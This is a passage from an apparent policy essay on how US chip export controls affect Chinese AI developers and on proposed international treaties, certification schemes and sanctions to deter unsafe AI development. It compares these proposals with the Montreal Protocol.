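| Z.AI | Partly explain why GLM-5.5 missed its November date | Could move the release from the end of 2026 to early 2027 or later |
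| Moonshot | Have already slowed its work, according to one source | Could double the time between major releases |
| How the developer may adapt | Moonshot has begun to use answers from Google's and Meta's models | Moonshot is looking for computing power in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chip makers |

The second row is based on an explanation Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, gave to VOA. Everything under overseas computing is a forecast, and the one for Moonshot assumes it loses all access. The strongest evidence that the pressure has worked so far therefore concerns steps private companies took to protect their own products.

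The computing limits will probably matter more in 2027. Moonshot reportedly gave up a $150 million deal to use Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips in Indonesia, and a source said that computing power within China could not replace what it rents abroad. Moving to Europe would not exempt the company from the rule, which applies to large data centres everywhere. But the bureau may grant some licences, and a European operator below the threshold does not need one.

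Developers can also adapt by using fewer chips or different ones. In late November Z.AI released GLM-5.4, a 750-billion-parameter model that the company says performs as well as models three or four times its size. Z.AI and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei to train models on its Ascend chips. Paul Triolo, a technology consultant, told VOA that 2027 would be critical for finding out whether Chinese chips can sustain long training runs. Chan expects China to fall further behind in the near term but to become less vulnerable to American restrictions over time. The United States is therefore giving up some of its future leverage in exchange for a delay now.

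### Why this is denial

None of these American measures offers relief in return for safeguards. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security eased its policy on selling Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) requires a seller to show that American customers will not have to wait longer for chips, and it limits sales of a product to China to half of that product's American sales. The buyer must keep unauthorised users out, and an independent laboratory must test each shipment to confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the seller claims. Nobody has to test the models that the buyer will train on the chips.

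The November rule exempts only one type of AI, the recommendation systems that online shops and social networks use to rank products and posts. A Chinese company can keep its access to overseas chips if it uses them only for that, but not by making a chatbot safer. A policy from May 2025 comes closer to penalising dangerous conduct. A foreign company that trains a model for a Chinese one now risks being added to the Entity List if the model could support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025). The risk depends on whom the model is for and what it could do for them, and the policy does not promise that a developer can avoid a listing by adding a filter.

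A Chinese developer has almost the same chance of losing the chips whether it adds safeguards or not, so e is close to p in the compliance condition and the size of the loss hardly matters. Under these rules, nobody has threatened developers with a penalty for ignoring safety, so the record provides little evidence about whether Chinese developers would respond to deterrence. It does suggest that denying chips can delay a model by months but not stop its developer.

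That delay may still be useful. Moonshot and Z.AI have released many of their models as open weights, which they can't take back. A later release gives others more time to repair software that the model could help attack. But nobody has reported that either company used the extra months to test its safeguards. A company that is short of chips may test less, because testing uses chips too.

A conditional licence could turn the same restriction into an incentive. Suppose the bureau let Moonshot rent enough chips for its next model on the condition that an independent laboratory test the model for a month before release. Without the licence, the model would be six months late. If the chance of losing access were 80% if Moonshot refused the test and 10% if it agreed, refusing would add an expected 4.2 months of delay, far more than the one month for the test.

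The purpose of US controls makes them hard to use as a reward for safer AI. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the aim as stopping companies from getting around restrictions on sensitive technology. A Chinese model that refuses to help terrorists could still help the Chinese army, so a US government that fears that army has little reason to reward the safeguard. The Chinese government might also forbid its developers to admit foreign testers.

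### Penalties that countries would impose together

The November rule is aimed at countries as well as companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) warns that the United States may restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion, or make it harder for them to buy chips. The United States alone would decide which countries had tolerated evasion and how to respond. Researchers have proposed several ways for groups of countries to make such decisions together and to aim the penalties at unsafe AI.

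*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an international organisation that would certify countries. It would set minimum standards for civilian AI and check whether each country had written them into law and enforced them on its developers. Certified countries would refuse imports from uncertified ones if AI had gone into the products. They could also stop selling specialised chips to uncertified countries. A certified country that didn't apply both restrictions might lose its own certificate.

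The United States already limits flights by foreign airlines whose home regulators fall short on safety. In 2021 the American aviation regulator found that Mexico's regulator did not meet international safety standards. Mexican airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States but could not add new ones until Mexico fixed the problems, which took more than two years. The limit applied to every Mexican airline, however careful, so the whole industry had a reason to want better inspectors.

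Amadori, Alfour and colleagues (2025) propose a more ambitious plan in *How Middle Powers May Prevent the Development of Artificial Superintelligence*. Countries other than the United States and China would form a coalition strong enough to deter both from building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything. Members would restrict trade in AI hardware and services with non-members, and agree on a series of red lines for AI research and a response to crossing each one. The penalties would rise from tighter export controls to targeted sanctions, then a broad embargo and finally complete economic isolation. In an extreme case, members could treat the development of superintelligence as equivalent to an armed attack and claim a right of self-defence.

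The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian research group that considers superintelligence likely to kill everyone, has drafted a treaty that the United States and China would lead. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a twentieth of what outsiders estimate for GPT-4, a 2023 model. Members would keep large groups of AI chips in places inspectors could monitor. They would normally respond to a suspected violation with trade restrictions, frozen assets, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council before trying sabotage or military force.

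| Proposal | What triggers a penalty | Who decides | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certification (Trager and colleagues) | A country fails to adopt or enforce the minimum standards | The international organisation certifies; member governments apply the trade limits | The country meets the standards and gains a certificate |
| Middle-power agreement (Amadori and colleagues) | A state or company crosses a red line on the way to superintelligence | Members act together, following responses agreed in advance | The target stops the forbidden work; holding back from the next red line avoids the next penalty |
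| MIRI's treaty (Scher and colleagues) | Credible evidence of forbidden training or research, inside or outside the treaty | Member governments, with a joint technical body to examine the evidence | Members confirm that the forbidden work has stopped |

Certification has the clearest route to relief, because a country can read the standards and ask for an inspection. It resembles the grey list of countries with weak controls on money laundering, and could have the same weakness, which is that countries may pass laws without enforcing them. Under the other two proposals, a target would have to prove that it has stopped something. This is harder, because a government that shows inspectors an idle data centre cannot easily prove that no other data centre exists.

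### The 20% threshold

A coalition of three small countries could not deter the United States, and trying would hurt its members. Amadori and colleagues therefore propose delaying the costly measures until the coalition accounts for 20% of world GDP and population.

The population requirement is harder to meet. The European Union, Britain, Japan, Canada, South Korea and Australia together have around 30% of world GDP but less than 10% of the world's people. Adding India would take the coalition well past both thresholds. Without India, it would need several of the largest developing countries, such as Indonesia, Brazil and Nigeria. These countries have less money to spend on AI safety and may care more about getting access to AI than about limiting it, so the coalition would probably have to offer them incentives to join.

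GDP and population also measure a coalition's general importance better than its power over AI. The Netherlands has about 1% of world GDP, but the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. South Korean companies make most of the fast memory that AI chips need. A coalition that included both countries could do more to slow an AI developer than a larger one without them, though developers could keep using the chips they already had.

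### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the most successful treaty to combine trade penalties with payments. It limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light. These include chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. The treaty first required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs. Members later agreed to end almost all CFC use by 1996 in rich countries and by 2010 in poorer ones. Every member of the United Nations has joined.

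The Montreal Protocol's trade ban made it expensive to stay out of the treaty. Members stopped importing CFCs from non-members in 1990 and stopped exporting CFCs to them in 1993. They also restricted imports of products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators. Non-members that made CFCs lost their customers in member countries, and non-members that didn't make them lost their suppliers there. Each new member shrank the market left to non-members. A non-member could escape the ban by showing that it kept to the treaty's limits.

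The members also considered banning goods made with the chemicals but no longer containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with them. They decided in 1993 that this was impractical because customs officers cannot tell how a circuit board was cleaned, although they can test a refrigerator for the chemicals. Trager and colleagues' import limits would have the same difficulty. Officials could block a chatbot from an uncertified country, but they could hardly tell whether an engineer there had used one to design a washing machine. The limits would be easier to apply if they covered only AI services and products that contain a model.

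The treaty also offered financial help. China and India stayed out at first and objected to paying for damage that rich countries had mostly caused. In 1990 the members agreed to set up a fund to cover poorer members' extra costs, such as the cost of converting a refrigerator factory. The fund began with $160 million for three years and would receive another $80 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Poorer members also had ten more years to meet the limits. Rich and poor countries had equal numbers of seats on the committee that ran the fund, so donors could not set all the terms.

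In the compliance condition, the trade ban raised L and the fund lowered D. Countries faced both at once, so it is hard to say which did more. The trade ban had few targets left after most countries had joined, so counting the penalties imposed would greatly understate its effect.

Russia also faced a penalty and received funding after it announced in 1995 that it would miss the treaty's deadline. The other members limited its exports of the chemicals while donors paid to close its factories. Russian production ended in 2000, four years late, but a penalty alone might have led Russia to leave the treaty.

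### Why the substitutes mattered

Companies could make refrigerators with other chemicals instead of CFCs, and some found that they could clean electronics with water or skip the cleaning. DuPont, the largest producer, made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, but they brought in only about 2% of its revenue. It dropped its opposition to international limits in 1986 and promised in 1988 to stop making CFCs. The limits also created a market for replacements that DuPont could sell. Some replacements turned out to warm the climate strongly, and in 2016 the members agreed to reduce them as well.

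A model with safeguards can replace one without them. Most customers who want help with programming would accept a model that refuses to plan a cyberattack, as long as it didn't refuse too many innocent requests. A certification scheme that required only tests and safeguards would therefore resemble the Montreal Protocol in leaving customers with an acceptable substitute. But AI developers have much more to lose than CFC producers did. New models drive Anthropic's revenue, whereas DuPont could have given up CFCs without inventing a replacement and still kept 98% of its sales.

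A government that believed in the promise of superintelligence would have no substitute for it. Narrower systems, such as those that predict the shapes of proteins, could provide some of the benefits, and MIRI's treaty would leave existing AI applications in use. But they would not give a country the military lead it might hope to gain from superintelligence, whereas countries did not expect a military advantage from CFCs.

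CFC violations were also easier to detect than AI training would be. In 2018, scientists who measure gases in the air reported that emissions of one banned CFC were rising. Others traced much of the increase to eastern China, the Chinese government acted against illegal producers, and emissions fell again. Air samples cannot reveal a training run, so inspectors would have to rely on records of chip sales and electricity use, and on visits to data centres. These methods work better for large projects than for small ones.

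### Retaliation and dependence

A country that joined a coalition against unsafe AI would risk retaliation from the target. In 2020 China put heavy tariffs on Australian barley and wine after Australia called for an inquiry into the origins of COVID-19. Exporters in Australia's partner countries could take over some of the lost sales, which gave those countries a commercial reason to stay out of the dispute. The DeepSeek case suggests that even the United States holds back when it needs something China can restrict.

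Amadori and colleagues reply that coalition members should escalate together, in steps announced beforehand. The target would then have to retaliate against all of them, which would hurt it much more than retaliating against one, and it could not claim that a single government had started the quarrel. Joint escalation would help, but the target could still treat members differently. The United States could offer one member cheap chips or lower tariffs to leave the coalition, and the most exposed member would have the most reason to accept. The coalition could use a common fund to compensate members for their losses, as the Montreal Protocol did for its poorer members.

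A coalition's dependence on American AI may be a greater weakness. European and Asian companies use American models and rent American computing power. The order against Fable 5 in June 2026 showed that the US government could cut off foreign users in an afternoon. A coalition that restricted American AI services would deprive its own companies of some of the same services, and those companies would complain before any American developer ran short of money.

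Proponents treat this dependence as a reason to act soon. Amadori and colleagues argue in *Modelling the Geopolitics of AI Development* that a middle power relying on an American or Chinese superintelligence is making a "Vassal's Wager", a bet that its protector will keep respecting its independence. If dependence is growing, a coalition formed today would have more leverage than one formed in five years. But this argument will not persuade a government that expects AI to remain an ordinary product with several competing suppliers. Such a government would see no need to confront either superpower, because it could buy from someone else.

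### Rewards too large to outweigh

Sanctions may also be too small to deter a government. Suppose the government of a $30 trillion economy thinks superintelligence has a 20% chance of bringing it $10 trillion. Giving up the project would cost it an expected $2 trillion. Successful sanctions in Hufbauer and colleagues' data cost the target an average of 3.3% of national income, or about $1 trillion a year for this economy. If p − e is 0.5, the sanctions would have to last more than four years to deter the project, and the government might expect to finish before then.

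The middle-power proposal includes two answers to this problem. One is that its penalties escalate far beyond ordinary sanctions to complete isolation, which would cost much more than 3.3% of income. That raises L, but it also makes the threat less credible, since isolating the United States or China would cause a depression in many member countries. The other is that superintelligence would be a disaster for whoever built it. A government that accepted this would no longer expect $10 trillion, so a moderate penalty might be enough.

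MIRI's treaty proposal, by Scher and colleagues, relies even more on that second answer, because the two countries with the most to gain would have to lead the treaty. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for this does not yet exist. Their proposal also relies less on financial losses, since monitoring chips and banning large training runs would leave anyone who cheats without the means to succeed. Trager and colleagues avoid part of the problem by leaving out military AI, which governments would be least likely to open to inspection, but a government could then continue a dangerous project by moving it to the military.

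### The case against safety treaties

Some critics object to any such treaty, however well its penalties work. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the United Nations in September 2025 that the United States rejected centralised international control of AI. Some also worry that honest countries would slow down while others cheated, which could give an advantage to whichever country was best at hiding its work. The Soviet Union, for example, signed the 1972 treaty against biological weapons and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history.

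MIRI's draft treaty centres on verification because the 1972 treaty had no inspectors. Members would track chips from the factory onwards and could demand inspections of suspicious sites. These measures address this weakness well as long as dangerous models need a lot of chips. But developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power. Scher and colleagues accept that this could make their treaty less effective, so they would also ban research into more efficient training.

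To enforce that ban, governments would have to watch what scientists study and publish, and officials could use those powers against critics or commercial rivals. A long halt would also delay any medicines and other inventions that more capable AI might produce. MIRI answers that the halt should end once developers can proceed safely, and that these drawbacks are small compared with human extinction. That argument may well persuade someone who puts the risk of extinction at 20%, but not someone who puts it at one in a million, who will think the treaty far more dangerous than the technology.

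Certification is easier to defend against these objections, because development could continue under minimum standards and each country would write its own laws. The standards could still become outdated within a year. Under the Montreal Protocol, scientists regularly reviewed new evidence, and members could tighten limits on chemicals already in the treaty without ratifying a new treaty. An AI organisation could update its tests the same way, but it would have to work much faster, since the ozone scientists usually took four years over each review.
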